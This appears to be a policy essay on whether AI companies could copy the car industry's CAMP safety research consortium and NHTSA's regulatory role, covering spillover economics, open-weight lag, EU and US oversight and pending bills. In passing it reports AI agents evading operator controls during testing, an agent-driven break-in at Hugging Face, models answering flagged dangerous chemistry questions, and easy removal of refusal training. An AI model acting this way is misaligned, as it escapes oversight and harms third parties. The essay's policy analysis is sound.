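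A more promising reply is that some questions remain relevant as technology changes, as CAMP's question about how drivers brake did. In AI, for example, the steps in making a biological weapon depend on biology and don't change when a new model comes out, so experts could agree on which steps are hardest for a beginner and use that list for years. Studies of how people come to overtrust an automated adviser should also keep some of their value. So should methods for checking whether an automated grader agrees with human judges, although the partners would have to repeat the check for each new grader.

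### The time before the research starts

CAMP's agreement began 20 months after its companies sent their proposal in August 1999. During that time, the membership changed and the partners settled terms with the government. On the same schedule, an AI consortium that made its proposal in March 2023 would have started research in November 2024 and would finish in May 2028. Shortening the experiments from years to weeks would not shorten the 20-month delay before research began.

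An AI consortium without government money could avoid some of that delay. But its members' lawyers would still have to agree on who may see which model, who owns the results and what the companies may discuss under antitrust law. These talks move at the pace of the most cautious company, even if its models are advanced.

Publication takes time as well. NHTSA published the final report on automatic braking in September 2011, 13 months after the project ended. NHTSA's *Crash Avoidance* lists the project's first and second annual reports as both published in June 2010, only two months before the project ended. Carmakers could tolerate the delay, and the partners already knew the results. An outside researcher who waited 13 months for a report on an AI model would probably be reading about a model that its developer had replaced.

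CAMP saved time at the start by carrying out the braking project as a numbered project order under a broader cooperative agreement with NHTSA, so the partners did not need a new agreement for each piece of research. AI companies could copy this by negotiating the general terms once and then approving projects of a few weeks or months. They would find it hardest to agree in advance on access to unreleased models. Without that access, even a quick project could begin only after the model was released.

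## What happens to joint research when results spread quickly?

A joint project can disappoint the companies that paid for it, even if it finishes on time, when their rivals get the results for free. Economists call the share of a firm's research benefit that reaches its rivals without payment "spillover." Information leaks in every industry, but an AI company can put a leaked idea into its product much sooner than a carmaker can. This makes pooled research more valuable in some ways but also harder to sustain.

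### How ideas travel between carmakers

A carmaker can learn how a rival's new system works by buying the car and taking it apart. It can also read the rival's patent applications, which patent offices normally publish 18 months after filing. If the office grants the patent, other companies need a license to use the invention until the patent expires, up to 20 years after filing, so they may understand an idea long before they can freely use it.

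Technology spreads faster through shared suppliers, because a carmaker can buy a warning radar without learning how to make it. But the carmaker still has to redesign the front of the car, change the tooling (the dies, molds and machines that make one model's parts) and repeat its tests, so it tends to wait for the next generation of the model. More than a decade after Honda first sold automatic braking, few vehicles had a system that met NHTSA's criteria, and a lack of knowledge about the technology can't explain much of that delay.

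The best-known measurements of how fast knowledge leaks cover American industry in general. The economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 firms and reported in 1985 that rivals generally knew about a company's development decisions within 12 to 18 months, and knew how a new product or process worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure how long one firm's work took to appear in another's, and found that the most common delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Companies seem to hear about a rival's idea well before they build on it.

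### How ideas travel between AI companies

AI research results spread when researchers publish papers, gossip and change jobs. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that California, where much of the AI workforce is employed, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The law still protects trade secrets, but researchers who move still remember which experiments failed at their last company.

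A company can also reconstruct a rival's work from the little that is public. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two examples. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training. Just knowing that something is possible may persuade rivals to put more effort into it.

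AI companies can also train a model on a rival model's answers, which people in the industry loosely call distillation. Carmakers have no equivalent. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation could let a company reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power. But Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, concludes that distillation contributed at most a little to Moonshot's strong Kimi K3 model. In October 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill that, according to MeriTalk, would have a federal standards agency define distillation attacks and draw up voluntary standards against them.

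Distillation may spread safety less well than capability. The copying company chooses which questions to ask its rival's model, so it can collect answers about mathematics and programming without collecting any examples of refusals.

Rivals can also study open-weight models, whose parameters, or weights, are public. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open model with the highest score on its capability index and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The average gap was six months if the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than any closed model's. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

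The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions their developers can't prepare for, and closed companies don't always release their best models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap in hacking skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The most recent estimate, dated October 16, 2026 on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is six to seven months.

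All these figures measure how soon open models catch up in capability. They don't measure copying, since a company can catch up through its own research, and they don't measure how fast safety knowledge spreads.

### One safety technique, from first paper to rivals' products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a safety technique whose spread is easy to follow. In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an early version. People compared short clips of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one, and a program learned from their choices. OpenAI later adapted the method to language and used it to train InstructGPT, which it was selling by January 2022.

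Anthropic published its own version less than three months later, but it had not copied InstructGPT in that time. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, so the idea had spread through people as well as papers. In July 2023, Meta released chat versions of its Llama 2 model, also trained on human feedback, for anyone to download. The technique took about four and a half years to get from the first paper to OpenAI's product, but only another 18 months to appear in a rival's free download.

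This is a favorable example because the technique also made models easier to sell. A technique that only made them safer could become public just as fast and still take much longer to reach rivals' products. The example is also awkward for supporters of a consortium, since researchers at two rival companies wrote the first paper together without one.

### When do rivals do more research together?

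*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) presents the standard economic model of this problem. Two firms that sell the same product first decide how much research to do, then how much to produce. The paper examines what happens if they coordinate their research but still compete in production.

If the firms together produce *Q* units, the price is *a* − *bQ*. Making one unit costs each firm *A* before any research. Research by firm 1 in the amount *x*₁ lowers its own unit cost by *x*₁ and its rival's by β*x*₁, where β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. Firm 1's unit cost is therefore

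*A* − *x*₁ − β*x*₂

Research in the amount *x* costs γ*x*²/2, so doubling the result costs four times as much. If each firm chooses its research separately, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(2 − β) / [4.5*b*γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

If they choose it together to maximize their joint profit, each does

*x* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + β) / [4.5*b*γ − (1 + β)²]

The two amounts are equal when β is one half. To see why, consider how much firm 1 sells once both have done their research:

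[(*a* − *A*) + (2 − β)*x*₁ + (2β − 1)*x*₂] / (3*b*)

The rival's research affects firm 1 through the term 2β − 1. It lowers firm 1's costs by the spillover, β, but it lowers the rival's own costs by the full amount, which makes the rival a stronger competitor. These two effects cancel out when β is one half. When β is higher, each firm's research helps the other on balance. A firm deciding alone ignores that benefit and does less research than is best for the pair, so coordination leads both to do more. When β is below one half, each firm's research hurts the other on balance, so coordination leads both to do less.

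For an example with numbers, let *a* = 120, *A* = 60, *b* = 1 and γ = 2. With a large spillover of 0.8, each firm's research is

separately: 60 × 1.2 / (9 − 1.2 × 1.8) = 10.5
together: 60 × 1.8 / (9 − 1.8²) = 18.8

With a small spillover of 0.2, it is

separately: 60 × 1.8 / (9 − 1.8 × 1.2) = 15.8
together: 60 × 1.2 / (9 − 1.2²) = 9.5

The table adds the price and each firm's profit.

| | β = 0.2, separately | β = 0.2, together | β = 0.8, separately | β = 0.8, together |
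|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research per firm | 15.8 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 18.8 |
| Price | 67.4 | 72.4 | 67.4 | 57.5 |
| Profit per firm | 443 | 476 | 582 | 625 |

Coordinating research raises the firms' profits whether the spillover is large or small. Customers also gain when it is large, because the firms do more research and the price falls. When it is small, the firms make more money by doing less research and charging more. So rivals' eagerness to coordinate is no evidence that the public will benefit.

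The comparison assumes that coordination leaves the spillover, β, unchanged. In an erratum published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) note that members of a research agreement share more with each other than unconnected firms do, and that β reaches 1 if they share everything, as in a joint laboratory. In the example, if an agreement raised the spillover from 0.2 to above about 0.65, firms would do more research together than they had done separately. With complete sharing, each would do 24 instead of 15.8. A consortium that only coordinates budgets could therefore reduce research in an industry where sharing enough results would increase it.

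### Is the spillover in AI above one half?

Nobody seems to have measured β for AI safety research. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect general, pre-competitive research to spill over more than work on a specific product, which suggests that β is high for much of this research. The open-weight lag is harder to use as evidence of β because it is a length of time, while β is a share of the benefit.

We can roughly convert the speed of spread into β if we also know how long a result stays useful. Suppose rivals can use a company's finding after four months. If the finding is useful for a year, they have it for eight of those twelve months, and β is about 0.67. If new models make it obsolete after six months, they have it for only two, and β is about 0.33. AI findings spread faster than automotive ones but also go out of date sooner, so speed alone doesn't put β above one half for AI, though it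 probably does for longer-lasting questions, such as how to check an automated grader.

### What the model leaves out

In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, research only lowers production costs. A safety technique may instead make the product worse, as some refusal training does. If customers won't pay for the added safety and the company doesn't expect to bear the cost of an accident, it gains nothing from such research and would choose to do none, alone or with a rival, whatever the spillover rate β.

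The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies also have too little incentive to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. Coordination makes each company consider the benefit to the others, but not the benefit to the public.

Coordination could sometimes even reduce safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that provides a language model and several competing companies that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product companies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, so if they decided together, they would have a reason to cut back, much as in the example with a small spillover. The model provider may invest too little because others keep part of the gain.

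In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, more research always benefits customers because it makes the product cheaper. This does not hold for dual-use AI research, where a result may help a company build a more dangerous system. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) shows a related problem in a model of competing developers, where cheaper computing power can make developers more or less safe, depending on whether it improves safety or performance faster. A consortium that gave its members free computing time for safety research could have the same problem if members then moved their own computers to other work.

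In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models research that lowers the risk of catastrophe instead of costs. Three companies race to build AI that surpasses human scientists, and the risk of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. Safety knowledge reduces the risk at every later stage. Even if every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall only to 53.6 percent. If the companies instead agreed on the pace that was best for them jointly, it would fall to 4.1 percent. Gan took the 75 percent from another group's scenario, so none of these figures is a forecast. But they show how an industry could do much more safety research and remain in great danger because it was moving too fast.

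D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also assume that the firms' research adds up, so two firms never waste money discovering the same thing. Their model therefore leaves out the saving from avoiding duplicate research, which the carmakers' engineers noticed in 1988, and to that extent it understates the case for pooling.

### Why pay to join?

The model has only two firms, so it leaves out the outsiders who can benefit from a real consortium's results without paying. Suppose five AI companies consider a $10 million project whose full results would be worth $3 million to each. None would fund it alone, but if all five join, each pays $2 million and comes out $1 million ahead. If one stays out and the others go ahead, it pays nothing and still gets the share β of the $3 million. With β at 0.8, that is $2.4 million, compared with the $1 million it would gain by joining. Joining is the better choice only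 if β is below one third.

The project could survive one free rider, because the remaining four would pay $2.5 million each and still gain. If another left, the last three would pay $3.3 million each for something worth $3 million, and the project would collapse. So each of the four has a reason to stay, provided it knows the others would give up without it. The companies could also spend a long time waiting to see which of them stays out.

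The numbers are invented, but in general a high β makes coordinated research more valuable and membership less attractive. Government money eases this conflict. If the government paid 65 percent of the cost, as it probably did for CAMP, each of the five companies would pay $0.7 million, and joining would be worthwhile up to a β of about 0.77.

CAMP's members also got to help write test procedures that a regulator might later use, and they knew the results months before outsiders could read them in NHTSA's published reports. An AI consortium could offer its members early access too, but the advantage would be small if the findings leaked within a few months. The consortium could try to keep outsiders from using the results, but this would raise an antitrust problem.

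### Containing a dual-use result

Fast spread matters even more when a result makes models both safer and more capable. Carmakers outside CAMP could do little harm with its procedures for testing a collision warning. But if a training method leaked from an AI consortium, a company could benefit from using only the part that improved performance. If that company then released its model's weights, nobody could take them back. AISI notes that users of an open-weight model can often easily undo its refusal training, and that the developer can no longer monitor or ban them.

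The members could respond by keeping dual-use results to themselves. But then other companies would also go without the safety benefit. The members would be pooling research that made their own models more capable, so a consortium formed for safety would help them stay ahead of other companies.

In Gan's model, by contrast, if every company published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead by racing, and they would all slow to the pace they would have chosen together. On that view, a leak of dual-use results does some good. But Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late, withhold some findings and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. Because the slowdown depends on companies sharing everything, a consortium that published one training method would leave the race mostly unchanged.

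### The case for letting results spread

Some people would say that the quick spread of results is a benefit rather than a problem. If a technique makes models safer, the public gains each time a rival copies it, and a company may want it copied. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* mentions that an AI accident comparable to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful company therefore has a selfish reason to give its safety methods to careless ones. Training with human feedback spread openly through the industry, without anyone having to negotiate a membership agreement.

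*Position* (2025) would go further and require frontier companies to release a small version of each large model. Outside researchers could study it freely and develop safety methods, which the companies could then apply to the large model. The proposal's supporters expect this to cost a company little more than one extra training run. The proposal also depends on methods developed on a small model working on a large one. This isn't certain, since training on human feedback affected Anthropic's small and large models differently.

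The case against a consortium seems strong to me for a finished technique that companies want to use. Publication is quicker than any joint agreement and reaches companies that would never join. But publication does less to get the research done in the first place. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies do too little safety research because it has large fixed costs and the benefits spill over to others. Companies also tend not to publish failures. A company that spends six months on a safety method that doesn't work has little reason to write it up, so its rivals may each spend six months finding out the same thing.

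## Who would do for AI what the road safety regulator did for cars?

Governments can fund research that no company has enough reason to pay for. The Department of Transportation provided much of CAMP's funding, but one of the department's agencies, NHTSA, could also regulate how the same carmakers built their cars and make them repair those they had already sold.

### What NHTSA and its parent department did

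The two bodies did several separate jobs, which people tend to lump together as sponsorship. They paid for research and had a say in choosing the questions, although in 1999 the companies proposed the projects and the department only had to accept them. They supervised the work through the terms of the agreement and the reports CAMP owed them. NHTSA then published the results, so carmakers outside CAMP could read them.

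NHTSA also used research in its ratings for car buyers, adding collision warnings and later automatic braking, and it is still expanding the ratings. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* reports that 102 models from ten carmakers met its new criteria for protecting pedestrians. Carmakers don't have to do well in the ratings, but buyers can see which ones do.

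Two legal powers backed all this. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, NHTSA sets standards that every new car must meet, and it can order a carmaker to fix a dangerous defect at the company's expense. Carmakers certify that their own cars meet the standards. NHTSA buys some cars to check, but it does not approve cars before they go on sale.

These powers gave companies a reason to join research that they could have left to others. The 1966 act requires standards to be "stated in objective terms," so NHTSA cannot regulate a device until there is a test that gives the same result each time. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back the agency's airbag rule because it didn't specify the test dummy precisely enough. CAMP's work produced tests of the kind NHTSA needed. By helping to write a test, a carmaker could make sure it didn't favor a rival's technology, rather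 than risk later having to meet a standard its competitors had shaped.

Companies seldom give this as their motive, so it is partly an inference. The timing of their research on communication between vehicles supports it, since eight carmakers aimed to finish before the government's decision in 2013.

The same powers could also lead companies to delay the research. If NHTSA needs a test before it can write a rule, a carmaker that dislikes the rule benefits from every year the test isn't ready. A regulator that relies on companies for research has to watch for such delays, and having its own laboratory helps. NHTSA did some of its own research on automatic braking alongside CAMP's.

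### Neutral bodies between companies and the regulator

A regulator that can order recalls is an awkward research partner for carmakers, because the data they share might reveal a defect. NHTSA and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centers for the federal government, got around this in 2018 by setting up the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). Carmakers tell MITRE which safety devices each of their cars has, NHTSA supplies police reports of crashes, and MITRE links the two. According to MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, eleven carmakers with nearly 80 percent of the American market now take part. The government sees only combined results, while each carmaker also gets a private comparison of its own cars with the average.

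Within PARTS, NHTSA has no more authority than the companies it regulates. NHTSA's *PARTS* explains that each participant has one vote, nothing goes ahead unless all agree, and anyone can leave at any time. The Department of Transportation pays the whole cost. A legally binding charter and further agreements limit what anyone may do with the data.

The first study, by Aukema, Berman and colleagues, in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, covered 47 million vehicles from eight carmakers. Nobody had reliable figures for how far each car had been driven, so the team could not simply count crashes per mile. It compared cars that ran into the car ahead with cars that somebody else hit from behind. Automatic braking should prevent crashes of the first type but make little difference to a car's chance of being hit. The reduction in crashes is therefore

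1 − (striking cars with the device ÷ struck cars with it) ÷ (striking cars without it ÷ struck cars without it)

Aukema and colleagues estimated that warnings and automatic braking together cut crashes into the car ahead by 49 percent, after adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and the weather. Warnings alone, the subject of CAMP's first project, cut them by 16 percent. The method compares how many cars hit the car ahead with how many are hit from behind. If 100 cars without the device hit the car ahead for every 100 hit from behind, and only 51 cars with it do, that is a 49 percent reduction. The method would overstate the benefit if automatic braking made cars more likely to be hit from behind.

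Pooling data matters most for small effects. The first study could not detect any benefit to pedestrians from automatic braking designed to protect them. The second, completed in January 2025 with data on 98 million vehicles, found 9 percent fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles.

PARTS earns carmakers' trust by keeping their names out of its results. Every figure must combine data from at least three companies, so buyers cannot use the reports to find out which car brakes best. The consensus rule also lets any member block a study that might embarrass it.

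The Health Effects Institute in Boston gives its sponsors much less control. Since 1980 it has funded research on air pollution and health, at first mainly on vehicle exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates exhaust, has typically provided about half of its core budget, and makers of vehicles and engines the other half. The sponsors can suggest topics, but the institute's own scientific committee chooses the studies. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes them whichever side they help. It doesn't recommend policies. As with CAMP, companies had a legal reason to pay, because the Clean Air Act required them to show that their emission controls did not create new health risks.

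The institute is probably best known for settling an argument over private data. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on fine particles in the air, relying heavily on two long studies that linked the particles to early death. Industry critics demanded the underlying data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality, so they gave the data to the institute instead. A team that the institute selected reanalyzed it and confirmed the main findings in 2000.

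AI could use both arrangements. Companies hold records of what goes wrong when people use their models, and something like PARTS could pool them without exposing any one company, though anonymity would be weak with so few frontier companies. If three of them combined their figures, each could subtract its own and learn the average of the other two. A body like the Health Effects Institute would be better for questions a company might not want answered, such as whether its published safety claims are true, because no sponsor could veto the study.

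### Who does each job for AI

Several governments now have bodies that do parts of NHTSA's work, but none does all of it.

| Job | Who did it for cars | Closest counterpart for AI in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying for research | Department of Transportation | UK AI Security Institute | Money for rivals to do research together |
| Choosing the question | The companies and the department | US and UK institutes | A program that companies commit to |
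| Supervising | Department of Transportation | UK institute, for research it funds | Authority over companies' own research |
| Publishing results | NHTSA | UK institute | Regular American results |
| Ratings and rules | NHTSA | EU AI Office, for rules | Official ratings that customers can use |
| Powers in reserve | NHTSA | EU AI Office | An American federal equivalent |

The American body is a small center in the Department of Commerce. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its budget at $10 million a year. CAMP's three projects cost about $6 million a year from 2001, roughly the same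 after inflation.

The center has also lost people and stopped publishing its model evaluations. One director lasted only days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and nobody has held the job permanently since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or suppressed findings. NHTSA isn't independent of the president either, since a political appointee runs it, but it publishes its tests and the results for each car model, so interference would be easier to spot.

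CAISSI still does some useful work as a convener. It worked with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to write ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that members of a consortium run by CAISSI's parent institute commented on them. CAISSI also worked with the company Scale AI on DualChem, 600 chemistry questions that could have harmless or harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that models often identified a question as potentially dangerous but answered it anyway. DualChem resembles CAMP's test-writing, except that the government worked with one test supplier rather than a group of rival developers.

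The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. It tests leading models, often before release, publishes research and funds outside scientists. In 2025 it started the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million whose backers include Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. The fund is the closest equivalent to the government's funding of CAMP, although its grants go to independent researchers. The institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so companies cooperate voluntarily.

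### Where AI does have a safety regulator

The United States still has no federal agency that can set safety standards for frontier models in general or order a company to withdraw one because it is dangerous. Regulators of particular products, such as medical devices, can act when those products contain AI, but that doesn't give them authority over the underlying model.

The statement is out of date in the European Union. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.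 Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

The European case also offers some evidence that companies cooperate when they could later face enforcement. Before enforcement began, independent experts drafted a code of practice, with developers taking part, that companies could follow to show they were meeting the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signing was voluntary, but a company that didn't sign would have to show compliance some other way. However, the AI Office does not pay rival companies to do research together, and it has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

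American states have taken on smaller parts of the job. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that policymakers consider outside evaluations, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. California's law of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It does not require outside audits. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting an incident. Neither state can recall a model, but the incident reports they receive could supply some of the data that a PARTS for AI would need.

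### Voluntary measures from the White House

The federal government has so far asked companies to cooperate but has not required them to. In an executive order of June 2, 2026, President Trump told agencies to design a scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. MeriTalk reports that the order rules out any mandatory license.

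Under the order, the NSA director both sets the classified threshold for these models and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outsider would catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centers, including one run by MITRE, act as independent assessors. NHTSA also writes standards and decides whether cars meet them. This works well enough because NHTSA publishes the standards and the test procedures, so a carmaker can repeat a test whose result it disputes.

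The White House announced on August 3 that the scheme was final, but Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that it had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the starting date. The scheme was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Test questions should stay secret because models can learn them, but there seems to be less reason to keep companies and outside researchers from knowing what the tests measure.

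On September 29, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as one page long. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

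The promise most relevant to a research consortium is that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a common testing method or a government-appointed auditor. CAMP's members also met to agree on tests, but they had a detailed work plan and a government partner waiting for the results.

### Bills in Congress

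Several bills would give the federal government real power over frontier AI, but none had passed either house by the start of December 2026. Any that don't become law before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act may be the closest counterpart to the 1966 act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23 with support from both parties. It would require risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use in response to "an imminent catastrophic risk," according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That power resembles a recall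 but could also apply to a model the company has never sold.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lori Trahan, its leading Democratic supporter, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump could still veto what they pass.

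A bill that Obernolte co-wrote in the summer would establish CAISSI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That is ten times its current funding and more than enough to pay for a consortium of CAMP's size.

The American AI Security Act would go further than car regulation does. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, and it is now before two House committees. The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before release, and the developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, MeriTalk reports. Carmakers have never needed such clearance. They can sell a car after certifying themselves that it meets the standards, partly because NHTSA can order repairs later.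 A model cannot be recalled once its weights are public, which is an argument for examining it before release.

A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It has been with a House committee since July. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would have covered that month's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent built on OpenAI's models carried out the attack, which began during an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill covers systems offered to others and excludes incidents in structured testing. Car recalls don't face this problem, because a car on a test track rarely injures people outside the track.

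### NHTSA was a cautious regulator too

This may give NHTSA too much credit. The legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that Congress created the agency to make carmakers adopt better technology, but that it largely retreated from doing so. Courts demanded strong evidence for its rules and overturned some of them, but readily upheld its recalls. NHTSA therefore turned to recalls, which correct faults in cars already sold but seldom make later models safer than the law requires.

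In a 2017 article, Mashaw and Harfst argued that NHTSA had since resumed making rules, but that most required technology carmakers were already adopting, and that the agency increasingly relied on voluntary cooperation. Stability control fits their account. When NHTSA made it compulsory in 2007, the agency estimated that carmakers would have installed it in 71 percent of 2011 models without a rule. If carmakers had so little to fear, the threat of regulation can hardly explain why they joined CAMP.

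The carmakers' promise on automatic braking is a good test of this objection. In March 2016, NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety announced that 20 companies would make the system standard on almost all their cars and light trucks by September 2022. NHTSA said this was three years sooner than regulation would achieve it. Consumer groups had asked the agency for a binding rule in January 2016, and it turned them down in January 2017.

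All 20 companies had kept their promise by the end of 2023, whereas the binding rule may not take full effect until 2031. MITRE reports that the promised systems cut rear-end crashes by 46 percent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and by 52 percent in cars from 2021 to 2023. The improvement suggests that carmakers did more than fit the cheapest system that would satisfy the promise, though some of it would probably have happened without the promise.

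However, the standard carmakers had promised to meet was low. In the tests, a car approached a stationary target at 12 and 25 miles per hour, and it could pass by slowing by 10 miles per hour in one test or 5 in both. A car could therefore pass despite hitting the target at 15 miles per hour. The promise also didn't cover pedestrians, who have benefited much less. NHTSA's later rule is much stricter and does cover pedestrians, and carmakers challenged it in court.

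Mashaw and Harfst are largely right about NHTSA's caution, but the carmakers' promise doesn't show that the agency's powers were unimportant. Carmakers agreed to something they could do fairly easily, while NHTSA was already adding the technology to its ratings and could have begun work on a rule. Nobody can say how many would have agreed if NHTSA had lacked those options. It seems clear that the voluntary deal brought an existing technology into cars faster than a rule would have, but did less to push carmakers beyond what they already knew how to build.

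Even under this modest deal, the carmakers committed to more than AI companies have under the White House accord. The deal had a deadline, a common test and a measurable target, and NHTSA and the insurers' institute published each company's progress every year. The accord leaves the companies to work out their own standards, and by November 2026 the administration had not said how it would check whether they were keeping their promises.

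## Did the consortium model still work when driving became an AI problem?

Carmakers took on an AI problem when they began building self-driving cars, so the consortium model can be tested within the car industry. NHTSA was still the regulator and several veterans of CAMP took part, but the technology had come to resemble frontier AI. If experienced companies and a familiar regulator were enough to make joint safety research work, it should have worked here too.

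### From warning a driver to replacing one

A collision warning has a single function, and CAMP could list situations in which it should and shouldn't sound. An automated driving system has to handle whatever happens on the road. Much of its software learns from recorded driving how to recognize a cyclist or predict a lane change. *The Road to Optimal Safety* (Fodouop, 2023) notes that even the designers of such software often cannot explain how it works.

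Carmakers used to finish a car before they sold it. Fodouop contrasts this with companies that put automated cars on the road once they seem safe enough and then keep improving the software remotely. Remote updates can spread a safety fix quickly. In 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a white truck trailer with a bright sky behind it, and the driver died. Tesla used data from the crash to improve its software and sent the new version to its whole fleet. But it did not give other carmakers the raw data, so a rival whose software made the same mistake had to find its own solution.

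Frequent updates also make test results go out of date. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) explains that further training changes a model's behavior, so earlier evidence of its safety no longer holds. If testing took two to four weeks, as CAMP's procedures for collision warnings did, a company that updated its driving software every month would spend about half the month or more testing each version.

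Simulation can shorten the testing. According to figures that Fodouop cites, Waymo, the driverless-car company that began at Google, took ten years to drive 16 million kilometers on public roads but simulated 13 million kilometers a day. However, Ullrich and colleagues warn that the gap between simulation and reality is itself a risk. Developers also compete to have the best simulator. Any carmaker with a test track could repeat CAMP's trials, but not a result from a rival's private simulator.

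A robotaxi company also has much more to lose commercially by sharing its safety work than a carmaker did. A warning radar was one of a car's many features, but a robotaxi company sells the driving itself, and safety is much of what makes that driving good.

### The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium

In April 2019, Ford, General Motors and Toyota, all participants in CAMP's 2001 agreement, formed the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) with SAE International, an engineering society that writes technical standards. An Uber test car had killed a pedestrian the year before, and Congress had just failed to pass a law on self-driving cars. Shepardson reported for Reuters that the group would focus first on data sharing, guidelines for safe testing, and how the cars should interact with other road users. A Ford executive hoped the group's work would speed up standards that could lead to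 federal rules.

Daimler, Uber, Lyft, Honda and Volkswagen joined AVSC before the end of 2019. Waymo didn't join until January 2023, according to AVSC, and Amazon's Zoox joined later that year. By February 2025, the member list in Automotive Engineering's *AVSC develops best practices for traceable AV safety inspection protocols* (2025) no longer included Ford or Toyota. Ford may have left for business reasons, since Argo AI, its self-driving venture with Volkswagen, had closed in 2022. Ford still belongs to the industry's trade association, according to the association's submission to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026).

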